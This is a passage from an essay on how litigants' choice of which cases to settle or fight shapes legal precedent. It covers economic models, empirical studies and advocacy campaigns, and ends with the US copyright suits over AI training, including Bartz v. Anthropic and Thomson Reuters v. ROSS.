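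In Priest's theory "good" would mean efficient, but the arithmetic is the same whatever the word means. If the industry's lawyers bring most of the challenges, and they challenge the rules that cost the industry money, judges who decide by coin flip will produce a body of law that suits the industry. Anyone who checked the individual rulings would find no bias, since each side wins half of them.

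Judicial bias can outweigh the effect of selective litigation. If judges choose the rule that is bad for the industry three times out of four, the share of rules that are good for the industry falls to 40%. It would be 25% if litigants challenged good and bad rules equally often. Miceli (2008) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of accident law, in which the long-run mix of rules depends on selective litigation, judicial bias and precedent, and may not be efficient.

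Rubin later became more doubtful about efficiency. In *Judge Made Law* (1998), he concluded that these models had not shown that the common law is efficient, and that versions in which interest groups use the courts to enrich themselves predict inefficient law. He also reports Gillian Hadfield's 1992 objection that judges see only a biased sample of potential cases, which depends on the rules already in force. Even a judge who wants to find the best rule may therefore be unable to. Zywicki notes that scholars have used litigant-driven models to explain both why the common law once moved towards efficient rules and why it later moved away from them. Because the models can explain either change, they are useful only if one also knows which parties were organised at the time.

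### Judges with views of their own

Gennaioli and Shleifer (2005) criticised Rubin and Priest for saying little about how judges decide, and found that when judges have personal biases and changing a precedent takes them effort, the law converges to efficient rules only in very special circumstances.

Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, examine appellate judges who have policy preferences and can, with some effort, distinguish earlier cases. For example, a judge who sympathises with companies might rule that the data-protection statute from the first section requires them to guard only against known threats. A later judge who sympathises with customers can't discard that rule, but she can hold that it doesn't apply to medical records. The law now reflects two opposite biases, but it also takes account of a second fact that probably ought to matter, which is whether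 the records are medical. Gennaioli and Shleifer's main result, which they call the Cardozo Theorem after the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, is that the law improves on average even if judges strongly pursue their own agendas, because their biases offset one another and the rules become more precise.

In Gennaioli and Shleifer's model in *Overruling and the Instability of Law*, judges replace an old rule outright instead of distinguishing it. The resulting rules are unstable and rarely converge to efficiency, even when the model accounts for which disputes the parties choose to litigate.

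The Cardozo Theorem is somewhat reassuring about biased judges, but less so about strategic litigants. The biases cancel out only if judges with different sympathies shape the same rule. A party that can choose its court, or settle when it draws an unfriendly panel, may be able to keep a judge with other sympathies from adding an exception to that rule.

*The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, by Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, examines 465 state-court appellate decisions on the economic loss rule in construction disputes, which limits negligence suits over purely financial losses. Between 1970 and 2005 the law didn't converge, and it developed differently in different states, even though judge-made law should tend towards efficiency in a commercial field like this one if it does so anywhere. The parties' relative economic power and the claims plaintiffs chose to make both influenced how the law developed.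 A theory of strategic litigation would predict this, but richer parties may also have influenced the law just by hiring better advocates for the cases that happened to come up.

### Which disputes reach trial

Galanter's argument depends on settlement. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, estimate that about two-thirds of American lawsuits settle, and say that in other countries the figure is often 20% or lower. The usual explanation for settlement is that trials are expensive. If both sides agree on the odds at trial, they can settle for a payment that reflects those odds and save the cost of the trial.

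Let *J* be the damages and *c* each side's cost of going to trial, and ignore the much smaller cost of settling. A plaintiff who thinks she will win with probability *P*p should accept anything above *P*p*J* − *c*. A defendant who puts her chance at *P*d should pay anything up to *P*d*J* + *c*. No payment satisfies both of them, and the case goes to trial, when

(*P*p − *P*d)*J* > 2*c*.

If damages are $1 million and each side's costs are $100,000, the case goes to trial only if the plaintiff rates its own chance of winning over 20 percentage points higher than the defendant does.

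Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, asked which disputes would produce such a gap. They placed every dispute on a line according to how badly the defendant behaved. The legal standard is also a point on that line, and the plaintiff wins only if the defendant's conduct was worse than the standard. Both parties know the standard, but each makes some error in estimating where the dispute lies.

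Disagreement about the facts produces a large disagreement about the odds only in close cases, so mostly close cases reach trial. In Klerman and Lee's example, a plaintiff whose estimate falls exactly on the standard gives herself a 50% chance of winning. If the defendant's estimate is one standard deviation lower, he gives her a 16% chance, and with the costs above, that 34-point gap sends them to trial. If they disagree by just as much about the facts but both think the defendant behaved rather well, she may put her chance at 2.2% and he may put it at 0.1%, so they settle.

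This led to the article's best-known prediction, that if the parties estimate very accurately, only extremely close cases remain in dispute and plaintiffs win about half of them regardless of what the law is. *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (Lee and Klerman, 2016) proved that the prediction follows from the model's assumptions, one of which is that both sides have equal stakes. When the defendant has more to lose than the plaintiff has to gain, the defendant settles more of the cases it might lose, and the model predicts that plaintiffs will win less than half of the rest.

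Klerman and Lee's review of the evidence supports the general idea much better than the specific predictions. David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts read the files of settled and tried medical malpractice claims. Claims in which the doctor had made an error went to trial 10% of the time, and the others 23%, so the trials made the doctors look better than they were. But a study of injury cases in New York City found that settlements closely matched the expected awards at trial, which suggests little or no selection.

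The evidence on unequal stakes is weaker. A statistical study by Daniel Kessler and colleagues found that plaintiffs won 3.8% less often at trial when the defendant had more at stake, but the result was only borderline significant. Doctors who care about their reputations win most malpractice trials, as the theory predicts, but they also know more than their patients about what happened. Other models predict that the better-informed side will win more often for that reason alone. *Toward a Taxonomy of Disputes* (Siegelman and Waldfogel, 1999) tested the Priest-Klein model as a whole, including differences in stakes, and found that it fitted four of the six types of case studied.

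### When only the defendant cares about the rule

Rule value is what a favourable or unfavourable precedent is worth to a party in future disputes, excluding the sum now at stake. The settlement inequality can include this value. The numbers here are illustrative and don't describe any real company.

A company is sued for damages of *J* = $1 million, and a trial would cost each side *c* = $0.1 million. The company expects many similar claims, so a good precedent would save it *R* = $5 million and a bad one would cost it the same amount. The plaintiff will never sue again. Both sides agree that her chance of winning is *p*, and the judge is unbiased.

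She accepts anything above *pJ* − *c*, as before. The company has to consider the precedent as well. With probability *p* it loses $5 million in future cases, and with probability 1 − *p* it gains $5 million. It is therefore willing to pay up to

*pJ* + *c* + (2*p* − 1)*R*.

The two can settle if this is at least as much as she would accept. The damages cancel out, so *p* must be at least 1/2 − *c*/*R*, or 0.48 in this example. AI may make lawsuits cheaper, but that would hardly change this threshold, because it is already close to one half.

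If the plaintiff has a 70% chance of winning, she would accept $0.6 million and the company would pay up to $2.8 million, almost three times the damages she is claiming, so they settle. (This is one possible reading of the AI developer Anthropic's settlement with book authors in *Bartz*.) If she has a 20% chance, she would accept $0.1 million, but a trial is worth $2.7 million to the company, so it refuses to pay anything and the case goes to trial.

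Now suppose that half of all disputes involve strong claims and half involve weak ones. If all of them went to trial, defendants would win 30% of the strong claims and 80% of the weak ones, or 55% overall. But only the weak claims go to trial, so defendants win 80% of the cases that courts decide. A study of these decisions would find no error, because the judges treated every case correctly, but they never saw the strong claims.

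The company may not have to keep paying for long, because it needs to settle strong claims only until a court rules on a weak one and sets the precedent.

### When the plaintiff cares too

Now suppose the plaintiff belongs to a trade union that expects as many future cases as the company does. A good precedent for the company costs the union $5 million, and a bad one for the company is worth $5 million to the union. The plaintiff's side will now settle for no less than *pJ* − *c* + (2*p* − 1)*R*. The company's limit is unchanged, and it exceeds that minimum by 2*c*, or $0.2 million, whatever *p* is. If the two sides agree on the odds, they can settle every case, strong or weak, and the company no longer chooses which ones the court decides.

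At a 70% chance of winning, the union wants at least $2.6 million to settle, and the company will pay up to $2.8 million. At 20%, the union would pay up to $2.9 million to avoid a trial, but it doesn't need to if it can drop the case. Even a much less committed group would drop it. The plaintiff expects only $0.1 million from the trial, so a rule value of about $170,000 is enough to make the trial not worth the risk.

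Getting a strong case decided is much harder. The company will pay up to $2.8 million to prevent a ruling, and a plaintiff with a 70% chance of winning will turn that down only if the rule is worth more than $5.5 million to her side. An organised opponent of the company can therefore prevent bad precedents fairly cheaply, but to win a good one it has to value the rule more than the company does. If it does, the selection effect reverses, and plaintiffs will win most of the decided cases.

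Equal stakes also make trials more likely when the parties disagree about the odds. The whole rule is now at stake for both parties, so the condition for trial becomes (*P*p − *P*d)(*J* + 2*R*) > 2*c*. With these numbers, a disagreement of just under 2 percentage points is enough to cause a trial, compared with 20 points when neither party cares about the rule. Two organised opponents should therefore take many cases to trial, and by Priest and Klein's reasoning these will mostly be close cases, in which either side could win the precedent.

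This is why the main check on a party that selects its cases is an organised opponent with its own interest in the rule. Such an opponent can drop weak cases, refuse to settle strong ones and tell the court what the other side would rather leave out. A neutral judge can't provide this check because judges have no way to call for the cases that settled, and a single plaintiff has no reason to provide it.

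An organised opponent can drop only the weak cases it controls. A union may drop its own weak case, but the company can still win a precedent against a worker who sued alone. The NAACP had this problem with the covenant cases, and Levy's team filed *Heller* early to avoid it. To keep other people's weak cases from setting bad precedents, an organised opponent has to find out about them in time, and then persuade the plaintiffs to withdraw or the court to rule narrowly.

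### What the example leaves out

In the example, both parties know the odds. If the company instead thinks a plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning when she has a 70% chance, it will refuse to pay anything and will probably create the precedent it wanted to avoid. A large rule value makes this mistake expensive. Repeat players may make fewer such mistakes because they have seen more cases, but they will have little experience with a new legal question.

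The example also assumes that settlements have no effect on later claims. Galanter points out that lawyers who handle car accidents share information about settlements, which then work a little like precedents. A company that pays $2.8 million for a $1 million claim will attract more claims if people hear about it. Confidential terms help prevent this, but buying off plaintiffs gets harder as their number grows.

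A trial in the American federal courts also doesn't produce a binding rule unless the loser appeals. This gives the company a second chance to choose which cases set precedent, because if it loses at trial, it can pay the judgment and leave the legal question open. But a one-time plaintiff who loses may also decide not to appeal, and then the company wins the case without getting the precedent it wanted.

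The US government is the most experienced litigant in the Supreme Court, and figures that Galanter takes from the political scientist Robert Scigliano show how selective it was in the 1960s. The Solicitor General approved appeals to the Court in only a tenth of the cases the government had lost and could have appealed, while its opponents appealed in nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70% of its appeals, only slightly more than the two-thirds that appellants won in general. Its advantage was larger in the cases its opponents appealed. It won 56% of those, while the side defending an appeal usually won only about a third. Since the government hadn't chosen to appeal those cases, its selectivity can't be the main reason for its success. Scigliano also credits the office's expertise, its good standing with the justices and the Court's agreement with its legal views.

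Finally, some plaintiffs don't want money. In a survey of Detroit residents that Galanter cites, none of the people with a landlord-tenant problem said they had wanted justice or vindication of their rights, but 31% of those with a discrimination problem did. Galanter also quotes a lawyer who told a judge that his client wouldn't negotiate a settlement, after which the judge appointed a psychiatrist to examine the client.

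A plaintiff like Mr. Lin can force a decision that a company would have paid to avoid. But plaintiffs who insist on a trial don't necessarily have good cases. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (Eisenberg and Farber, 1997) assumes that individuals differ more than companies in their willingness to litigate, so some sue over claims that others would drop. In data on more than 200,000 federal civil cases, suits by individuals did go to trial more often than suits by companies, and the plaintiffs won less often. Many of the people who refuse to settle may therefore be bringing the weak cases that a company would have chosen to fight.

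## How often do such campaigns succeed?

There is no overall success rate for litigation campaigns, because nobody seems to keep a list of them and their results, and historians mostly write about the ones that won. Political scientists have instead counted cases to see whether experienced parties, interest groups, parties with many supporters and specialist lawyers win more often than others. The answers vary a lot from court to court. A party can also win its case without getting the rule it wanted, or get the rule and find that little changes.

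### Experienced parties on appeal

Songer, Sheehan and Haire (1999), in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?*, randomly sampled published decisions from every federal circuit for every year from 1925 to 1988. They sorted the parties into individuals, businesses, state and local governments, and the US government, and assumed that experience and resources increase in that order.

The appeals courts affirmed 72% of the decisions in the sample, so a party that mostly defends appeals will look successful even if it has no special skill. To correct for this, Songer and colleagues calculated each kind of party's net advantage, which is the share of its own appeals that it won minus the share of appeals against it that its opponents won.

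| Party | Wins when it appeals | Opponents' wins when they appeal | Net advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 26.1% | 38.7% | −12.6 |
| Businesses | 30.8% | 33.6% | −2.8 |
| State and local governments | 45.0% | 29.4% | +15.6 |
| US government | 51.3% | 25.7% | +25.6 |

Galanter's theory of repeat players predicts this order. It remained after Songer and colleagues controlled for criminal cases and the judges' political party. But businesses had a net advantage of only 6.3 points in cases against individuals, and in the 1960s individuals did better.

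The appealing party's strength affected the outcome more than the defending party's. Money and good lawyers should help either side, but only the party that lost in the lower court can decide whether to appeal. Songer and colleagues therefore tentatively suggest that experience matters more than wealth, partly because experienced parties know which losses not to appeal.

The government's figures probably overstate its skill. Many convicted defendants appeal with weak cases, and the government's advantage over individuals was 43.2 points in criminal cases but 26.7 in civil ones. Judges in those years also had to defer to federal agencies on many questions, which they have done much less since *Loper Bright*.

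The study has a more basic limit as evidence about campaigns, because it records who won each appeal but not whether the ruling was broad or narrow. It also leaves out unions and non-profit organisations. It doesn't show whether an interest group was paying for a case, so Dick Heller would have counted as an individual with no experience of the courts.

The pattern is weaker elsewhere. Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues (1987), in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?*, examined 5,904 cases from sixteen state supreme courts and found that stronger parties had an average advantage of only about 5 points. Songer and colleagues summarise an earlier study of the US Supreme Court, in which the federal government did best but poor individuals had a net advantage over state governments. Success there depended mainly on whether the justices at the time were liberal or conservative. The Supreme Court chooses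 its own cases, mostly hard ones, so a judge's views can affect the outcome more than in a routine appeal.

Lempert had objected that nobody had shown why repeat players win. Szmer and Songer give part of the answer in *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, using statistics and interviews with more than 60 appellate judges. Repeat players hire better lawyers, and those lawyers add to their success even after controlling for ideology. This supports the suspicion that some of the apparent benefit of choosing cases well comes from arguing them well.

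### Cases with an interest group behind them

Epstein and Rowland (1991), in *Debunking the Myth of Interest Group Invincibility in the Courts*, matched cases sponsored by interest groups with similar cases that had no sponsor and found that the groups were no more likely to win in the federal district courts. Studies of famous campaigns had created the impression that interest groups rarely lose to opponents without a group behind them.

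This is a better comparison than the raw win rates of well-known organisations, and it should lower estimates of how much sponsorship helps at trial. But a group that wants to change the law asks judges for more than an ordinary plaintiff does. If it wins equally often with more ambitious claims, its lawyers may be more effective, and matching can't easily correct for ambition. The finding also covers only trials, and campaigners usually care more about appeals.

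### Do amicus briefs help?

*The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court* (Kearney and Merrill, 2000) covers all 6,141 cases that the Court heard between its 1946 and 1995 terms. In cases with no amicus briefs, the petitioner (the party asking the Court to overturn a ruling) won 60% of the time, presumably because the justices tend to take cases that they think the lower court got wrong. Petitioners with amicus support did 9 percentage points better than this baseline in one decade and 4 points worse in another.

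Kearney and Merrill then compared three accounts of judging. If judges vote according to their ideology, briefs shouldn't matter. If judges want the approval of organised groups, the side with the most briefs should win. If judges are trying to apply the law correctly, a brief should help when it contains something useful. Kearney and Merrill cautiously concluded that the results fitted the last account best. Having one or two briefs seemed to help a side when the other had none, but larger advantages didn't. Briefs from experienced lawyers seemed to do better than others, and briefs for respondents did better than briefs for petitioners, perhaps because respondents more often had inexperienced lawyers who missed things. These results suggest that most of the dozens of briefs a modern campaign collects add little.

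Later researchers agree that amicus support can help a party but disagree about why. Collins (2004), in *Friends of the Court*, found that it raises a party's chances, and that the information in the briefs best explains this. But Spriggs and Wahlbeck (1997), in *Amicus Curiae and the Role of Information at the Supreme Court*, had found that the Court's majority opinions were much less likely to adopt arguments from briefs that only added points the parties hadn't made. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Hitt (2013) doubt that counting briefs is enough, because a brief from a powerful group sends the justices a different signal than one from a weaker group.

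Measuring the effect of amicus briefs has also become harder, because few Supreme Court cases now lack them and can serve as a baseline. *Assessing the Influence of Amici on Supreme Court Decision Making* (Mann and Fronk, 2022), an attempt to update the older research, covers about 4,500 amicus filings in 386 cases from the 2013 to 2018 terms, or nearly twelve per case.

Briefs can still help predict rulings. Many commentators expected the Supreme Court to end the Voting Rights Act's protection against racial gerrymandering in *Allen v. Milligan*. *What Social Science Can Teach Us Regarding Briefing* recounts a forecast that the Court would keep the protection, based on features of the briefs such as their number and length. The Court did keep it, in 2023. One correct forecast is weak evidence, and strong cases may simply attract more and longer briefs.

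### Specialist lawyers

The law professor Richard Lazarus argued in *Advocacy Matters Before and Within the Supreme Court* (2008) that a small group of specialists, paid largely by business, had become very good at getting the Court to take their clients' cases. Biskupic and her colleagues at Reuters tested a similar idea by examining more than 10,000 petitions that about 17,000 private lawyers had filed over nine years (*Chewing over the "power bar"*, 2014). They found that 66 lawyers took part in 43% of the cases the Court accepted. The ABA Journal's *66 lawyers have outsize influence on cert grants* reports that these lawyers were six times more likely than the others to get a case heard, and that 51 of them worked for firms with mainly corporate clients.

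The factor of six exaggerates how much hiring one of them would help a client. Reuters included only lawyers who had already had at least three petitions granted, so a high success rate was part of the definition. Specialists also choose promising cases, and clients with such cases look for specialists. Biskupic accepts that such a screening effect could exist, but adds that specialists also work hard to make weak petitions look worth hearing. Reuters went further in a letter reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, claiming that the Court now judges the lawyer as well as the case. The justices partly confirmed this, telling Biskupic that they notice who has signed a petition and that their clerks often mention when a case is likely to be well argued.

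Goldstein (2015), in *The Supreme Court bar as a tool of business*, replied that in his experience specialists also act against corporations, and that they help criminal defendants face the government's own specialists on more equal terms. Biskupic answers that conflicts of interest keep corporate firms from taking many consumer and employee cases, which leaves those clients with a smaller and less successful pool of lawyers. Both can be right. The figures on petitions cover only whether the Court agrees to hear a case, not who wins it.

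### Why win rates mislead

Ranking campaigns by win rate can put one that changed the law below one that did not. An organisation that sues only where precedent is already on its side could win nine cases out of ten and leave the law as it was, while one that attacks a precedent could lose nine cases before persuading the Supreme Court to overrule it in the tenth.

Settlement and withdrawal also distort win rates. A party that settles its weak cases, as the company in the earlier example did, improves its record without arguing any better. The mix of cases can also shift when the judges change. *The Haves and Have-Nots in Supreme Court Representation and Participation* (Widner and Gunderson, 2024) found that as the Supreme Court became more conservative between 2016 and 2021, the most politically disadvantaged groups took part much less and the most conservative groups much more. If disadvantaged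 groups now bring only their safest cases, their win rate could hold steady or even rise while the law moves against them.

A better study would begin with a legal question instead of a set of decisions. It would find every dispute that raised the question, including those the parties settled or dropped, and record which rule the courts applied before and after. It would then compare circuits where someone campaigned on the question with circuits where nobody did. The comparison would still be somewhat biased, because campaigners choose circuits where they expect to win.

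Courts assign many cases to judges more or less at random, so researchers can estimate how much the judge affects the outcome. Hubert and Copus (2022), in *Political Appointments and Outcomes in Federal District Courts*, estimate that drawing a Republican appointee raised the rate of outcomes favouring the defendant by 1.0 percentage point in cases filed under President Clinton and by 7.4 points in cases filed under President Obama. In Ninth Circuit civil rights appeals, a panel with a Republican majority made such an outcome 5.4 points more likely. Researchers could also use random assignment to study campaigns, by comparing the law ten years later in circuits where a campaign drew friendly judges and circuits where it didn't. That would show how much a favourable ruling affects later law, but not how much the choice of plaintiff helped to win the ruling.

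### What a victory changes

Gerald Rosenberg, a political scientist, argued in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that courts can almost never produce significant social change by themselves, because judges depend on other people to carry out their orders and seldom get far ahead of the elected branches. His main example is *Brown*. Ten years after the decision, only about 1% of black children in the South went to school with white children. That share rose quickly only after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which let the government withhold federal money from segregated schools, and then greatly increased school funding, so that schools had much more to lose by staying segregated.

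Critics answer that the courts did more than Rosenberg allows. The share of Black children in the South who attended school with white children rose from about a third in 1968 to more than four-fifths in 1970, and in those years the Supreme Court ordered Southern school districts to desegregate at once. Michael McCann objected to the way Rosenberg measured success. In *Rights at Work* (1994), he studied campaigns for equal pay in jobs done mostly by women, and found that lawsuits helped activists recruit members and put pressure on employers even when they won little in court. A union in Washington State won at trial but lost on appeal in 1985, and the state still agreed to raise wages. Rosenberg's argument that *Brown* was not enough by itself seems strong to me, but it doesn't show that the campaign was a waste of effort.

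Rosenberg's argument also applies less to a party that wants to be free of a rule than to one that wants others to act. Black families in the South needed thousands of hostile officials to obey *Brown*, whereas a company that gets a regulation struck down needs only to carry on with its business. Rosenberg recognises that court decisions work better when a market can put them into effect. After *Roe v. Wade* (1973), many hospitals refused to perform abortions, but private clinics opened to provide them.

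Still, removing one rule may not be enough. After *Heller*, cities and states kept most of their gun laws, and lower courts mostly let them. In *From Theory to Doctrine* (2018), Eric Ruben and Joseph Blocher examined more than 1,000 Second Amendment challenges from the years after *Heller* and found that about 9% succeeded. Many came from criminal defendants with weak claims, so the low rate reflects who brought the challenges more than the strength of the right. But gun-rights groups were unhappy enough with the lower courts to keep looking for another Supreme Court case, which they got in *Bruen*.

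### Overrides, narrow rulings and bad precedents

A legislature can undo a court victory. In 2007 the tyre company Goodyear defeated Lilly Ledbetter's unequal-pay claim because she had sued too long after the decisions that set her salary. The ruling would have protected other employers from similar claims, but Congress changed the law less than two years later. Judging by the Congressional Research Service's figures, such reversals are uncommon, and they are most likely when a ruling angers ordinary voters. A technical ruling that saves an industry just as much money may attract no attention.

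A party can also win its case without getting the legal rule it wanted. The owner of Masterpiece Cakeshop in Colorado had refused to make a wedding cake for a gay couple, and his lawyers wanted the Supreme Court to rule that the Constitution protected his refusal. In 2018 the Court ruled for him because state officials had shown hostility to his religion, without deciding that broader question. His lawyers' organisation had to bring another case, on behalf of a website designer, to win a broad free-speech ruling in 2023.

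The worst result for a campaign is a precedent that blocks later litigants. In *United States v. Miller* (1939), two men were charged with transporting an unregistered sawn-off shotgun. A trial judge dismissed the charge on Second Amendment grounds, and the government appealed to the Supreme Court, where nobody appeared or filed a brief for the defendants. The Court ruled for the government. For more than sixty years, most lower courts took the decision to mean that the amendment protected guns only in connection with a militia. Levy had good reason to fear that a criminal defendant would reach the Supreme Court before his own clients, because *Miller* had been a criminal case too.

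### What campaigns gain by losing

Douglas NeJaime, in *Winning Through Losing* (2011), argues that skilled advocates can use a defeat in court to their advantage. A loss can anger supporters, bring in donations and give an organisation a clearer purpose. Advocates can also use it to tell legislators and voters that the courts have failed and somebody else must act. His examples come from both gay-rights and conservative Christian groups.

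*Kelo v. New London* (2005) shows that a campaign can lose in court and still help change the law. A libertarian law firm represented homeowners whose city wanted to take their houses for private redevelopment, and it lost 5–4. The decision was so unpopular that more than 40 states passed laws to limit such takings, although some changed little. A win would have protected people nationwide at once, but the firm got part of what it wanted from legislatures that had shown less interest before.

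NeJaime shows that losses can have these effects, but not that they usually do. A loss also leaves a precedent that courts can apply until it is overruled. After the US Supreme Court upheld Georgia's law against sodomy in *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), a federal appeals court relied on the decision the next year to let the FBI refuse to hire gay applicants. Advocates turned to state courts and legislatures, and in 1998 Georgia's supreme court struck down the same law under the state constitution. *Bowers* remained federal precedent until the US Supreme Court overruled it in 2003.

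## What have the copyright suits over AI training settled, and who chose them?

In the copyright suits over AI training, the developers are the defendants. Authors, newspapers and a legal publisher decided whom to sue, when and in which court. That makes these suits a poor match for *Heller*, where the people who wanted a new rule also picked the case. A defendant can still influence precedent by choosing its defences, deciding which plaintiffs to settle with and which rulings to appeal, and seeking allies to file briefs.

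To train a model, a developer copies and stores books, articles and web pages, then runs them through the model so that it learns patterns in the text. Under US copyright law, copying a protected work without permission is infringement unless an exception applies, and developers rely on the exception for fair use. Williams (2026) reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* that, as of 5 November, US courts had still not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work.

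### The four fair-use factors

The Copyright Act lists criticism, news reporting, teaching and research as examples of fair use, and tells courts to weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copied work (copying a factual work is easier to excuse than copying a novel)
- how much of the work the defendant took
- the effect on the market for the work, or on its value

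There is no formula for combining them, but the purpose of the use and its effect on the market usually decide the case.

Under the first factor, courts ask whether the use is "transformative", which roughly means that the copier uses the work for a different purpose and doesn't just offer a replacement. Google scanned millions of whole books to build a search tool that showed readers short snippets, and in 2015 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that this was fair use. In 2023 the Supreme Court applied the first factor more strictly to Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, based on a photograph. The portrait looked quite different from the photograph, but the Warhol foundation had licensed it to a magazine to illustrate a story about Prince. The photographer sold her pictures for the same purpose, so the Court held that the first factor weighed against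 the foundation.

Training is hard to place between these two cases. Nobody reads the copies, and a model that learns grammar and facts from a novel isn't a substitute for the novel. But the finished model may write things that compete with the works it learned from. Where training falls depends partly on whether a court looks only at the copying or also at the resulting model.

### Two judges in San Francisco

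Two federal trial judges in San Francisco ruled within two days of each other in June 2025 on whether training AI on copyrighted works is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors had sued the developer of the Claude models. The company had bought and scanned many printed books, but it had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library. According to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but building a central library from pirated copies was not.

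In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but he thought training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He was worried about market dilution. A model trained on romance novels could produce so many new ones that human authors' sales would fall, even if none of the new books copied a sentence from theirs. The plaintiffs had barely argued this and offered no useful evidence for it, so Chhabria ruled against them on the record they had made. Alsup had rejected the same idea, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books.

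District judges issued both rulings, so neither is binding precedent. *Kadrey* was also a poor test case for authors, because the judge was willing to accept a dilution argument that their lawyers hadn't prepared. His discussion of that argument amounts to advice for future plaintiffs.

### How a settlement left *Bartz* unreviewed

After his ruling, Alsup let the three authors represent the owners of most of the pirated books that they could identify, and prepared for a trial on the piracy. Copyright law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the highest amounts reserved for wilful infringement. With roughly 480,000 books in the case, Anthropic could have owed from $360 million to $72 billion. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The National Law Review reports that the settlement has final approval, and *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*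 (Mills, 2026) dates that approval to July 2026.

The settlement ended the case before the Ninth Circuit could review either part of Alsup's decision. If the case had gone on, the authors could eventually have appealed the ruling on training, and the Ninth Circuit's answer would have been binding throughout the circuit. Other developers can still cite Alsup's opinion, and no higher court can now reverse it in that case.

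Anthropic may have settled just to avoid the trial, not to protect a favorable ruling as the company in the earlier settlement model would have. The $1.5 billion it paid is about four times the minimum damages and about a fiftieth of the maximum, so a company that cared nothing about precedent might have paid as much. Anthropic had also asked the Ninth Circuit to review Alsup's decision to let the authors sue as a group, which suggests that it feared the size of the claim more than the appeals court. By settling, it also gave up its chance of a binding ruling in its favor on training.

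The settlement only postponed an appellate ruling on training, because it covered Anthropic's past conduct towards one group of owners, and newspapers, music publishers and other authors had suits of their own. The large payment also gives every other rights holder an idea of what a piracy claim may be worth.

### The first appellate ruling: a search engine and its training memos

The first appeals court decision on whether AI training was fair use came in a case that began before ChatGPT existed. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each judicial opinion. ROSS Intelligence, a startup founded by three students from Toronto, wanted to build an AI search engine to compete with Westlaw. Thomson Reuters refused to license Westlaw's content to ROSS and sued it in May 2020. According to Stanford Law School's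 *Juelsgaard Clinic Urges Court to Protect Innovation in Legal Search* (2025), ROSS was in expensive litigation by 2021. It has since gone out of business.

*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) describes how ROSS trained its system. A contractor's staff wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions. They used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions, because this was easy. They also labelled the passages great, good, topical or irrelevant, and the system learned from the labels which passages answered which questions. ROSS's customers never saw a headnote. They typed a question and got back passages from the opinions, which anyone can copy freely.

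The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, normally sits on the Third Circuit. In 2023 he left fair use to a jury, but he changed his mind before the trial. In *Memorandum Opinion*, Bibas (2025) admits that he was slow to reach the right view and rules for Thomson Reuters, finding that ROSS infringed 2,243 headnotes. On 29 September 2026, three of his Third Circuit colleagues agreed with him.

The judges held that ROSS's use was commercial and "minimally transformative, at best", because Westlaw's headnotes and ROSS's search engine both help lawyers find the relevant law. ROSS argued that it had copied the headnotes only as an intermediate step. Courts had excused intermediate copying in some software cases where a company had to copy a rival's code to reach the parts that copyright doesn't protect. But ROSS could have trained on the opinions themselves. The second fair-use factor slightly favoured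 ROSS because headnotes are mostly factual. The third went against ROSS because it had copied whole headnotes. The fourth did too, because the judges found harm to Westlaw's business and to a growing market for licensing headnotes as training data.

### How the Third Circuit limited its own ruling

The Third Circuit called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that ROSS's system was not generative, meaning that it could only return existing text. According to the National Law Review, the court also responded in a footnote to the Justice Department, which had just told a New York court that training a large language model is transformative, partly because such a model can produce original responses. The Third Circuit wrote that ROSS's system couldn't do this, so the Department's concerns didn't apply.

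That footnote may help developers of generative AI when they argue about the first factor. But the court didn't need to decide anything about generative models to rule against ROSS, so the remark isn't part of the holding. Mills overstates the ruling in the other direction by reporting that AI training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The court counted the lost licences as one harm among others, and ROSS was selling a direct substitute.

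How the judges determined ROSS's purpose in copying the headnotes may matter more in later cases. They looked at the finished product, even though its customers never saw the headnotes. A court that treated a chatbot the same way would ask whether its answers compete with the newspapers it was trained on.

The licensing point risks being circular, because an owner loses a licence fee only if the copier needed a licence, and the copier needed one only if the copying wasn't fair. The Second Circuit dealt with this in a 1994 case about scientists at the oil company Texaco who photocopied journal articles. It counted only licensing markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. The National Law Review points out that it is still unsettled whether a market that developers created by signing licences should count against a highly transformative use.

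The Third Circuit's ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands. The main suits against generative AI companies are in New York and California, where courts can consider the ruling but don't have to follow it. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives in its title the view of the Copyright Alliance, a group of rights holders. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. On 2 December the Third Circuit refused to rehear the case (Moreno, 2026, *3rd Circ. Won't Rehear Ross' Westlaw AI Copyright Appeal*).

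The first case to be decided was a very bad one for generative AI companies, and they had no way to stop it. The company that ROSS wanted to replace had refused it a licence, and ROSS copied that company's material anyway, even though free material would have sufficed. The *Heller* lawyers filed early because they feared that a bad case would go first in the same way. The court's narrow opinion in ROSS's case limited the damage.

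### Appeals on side questions

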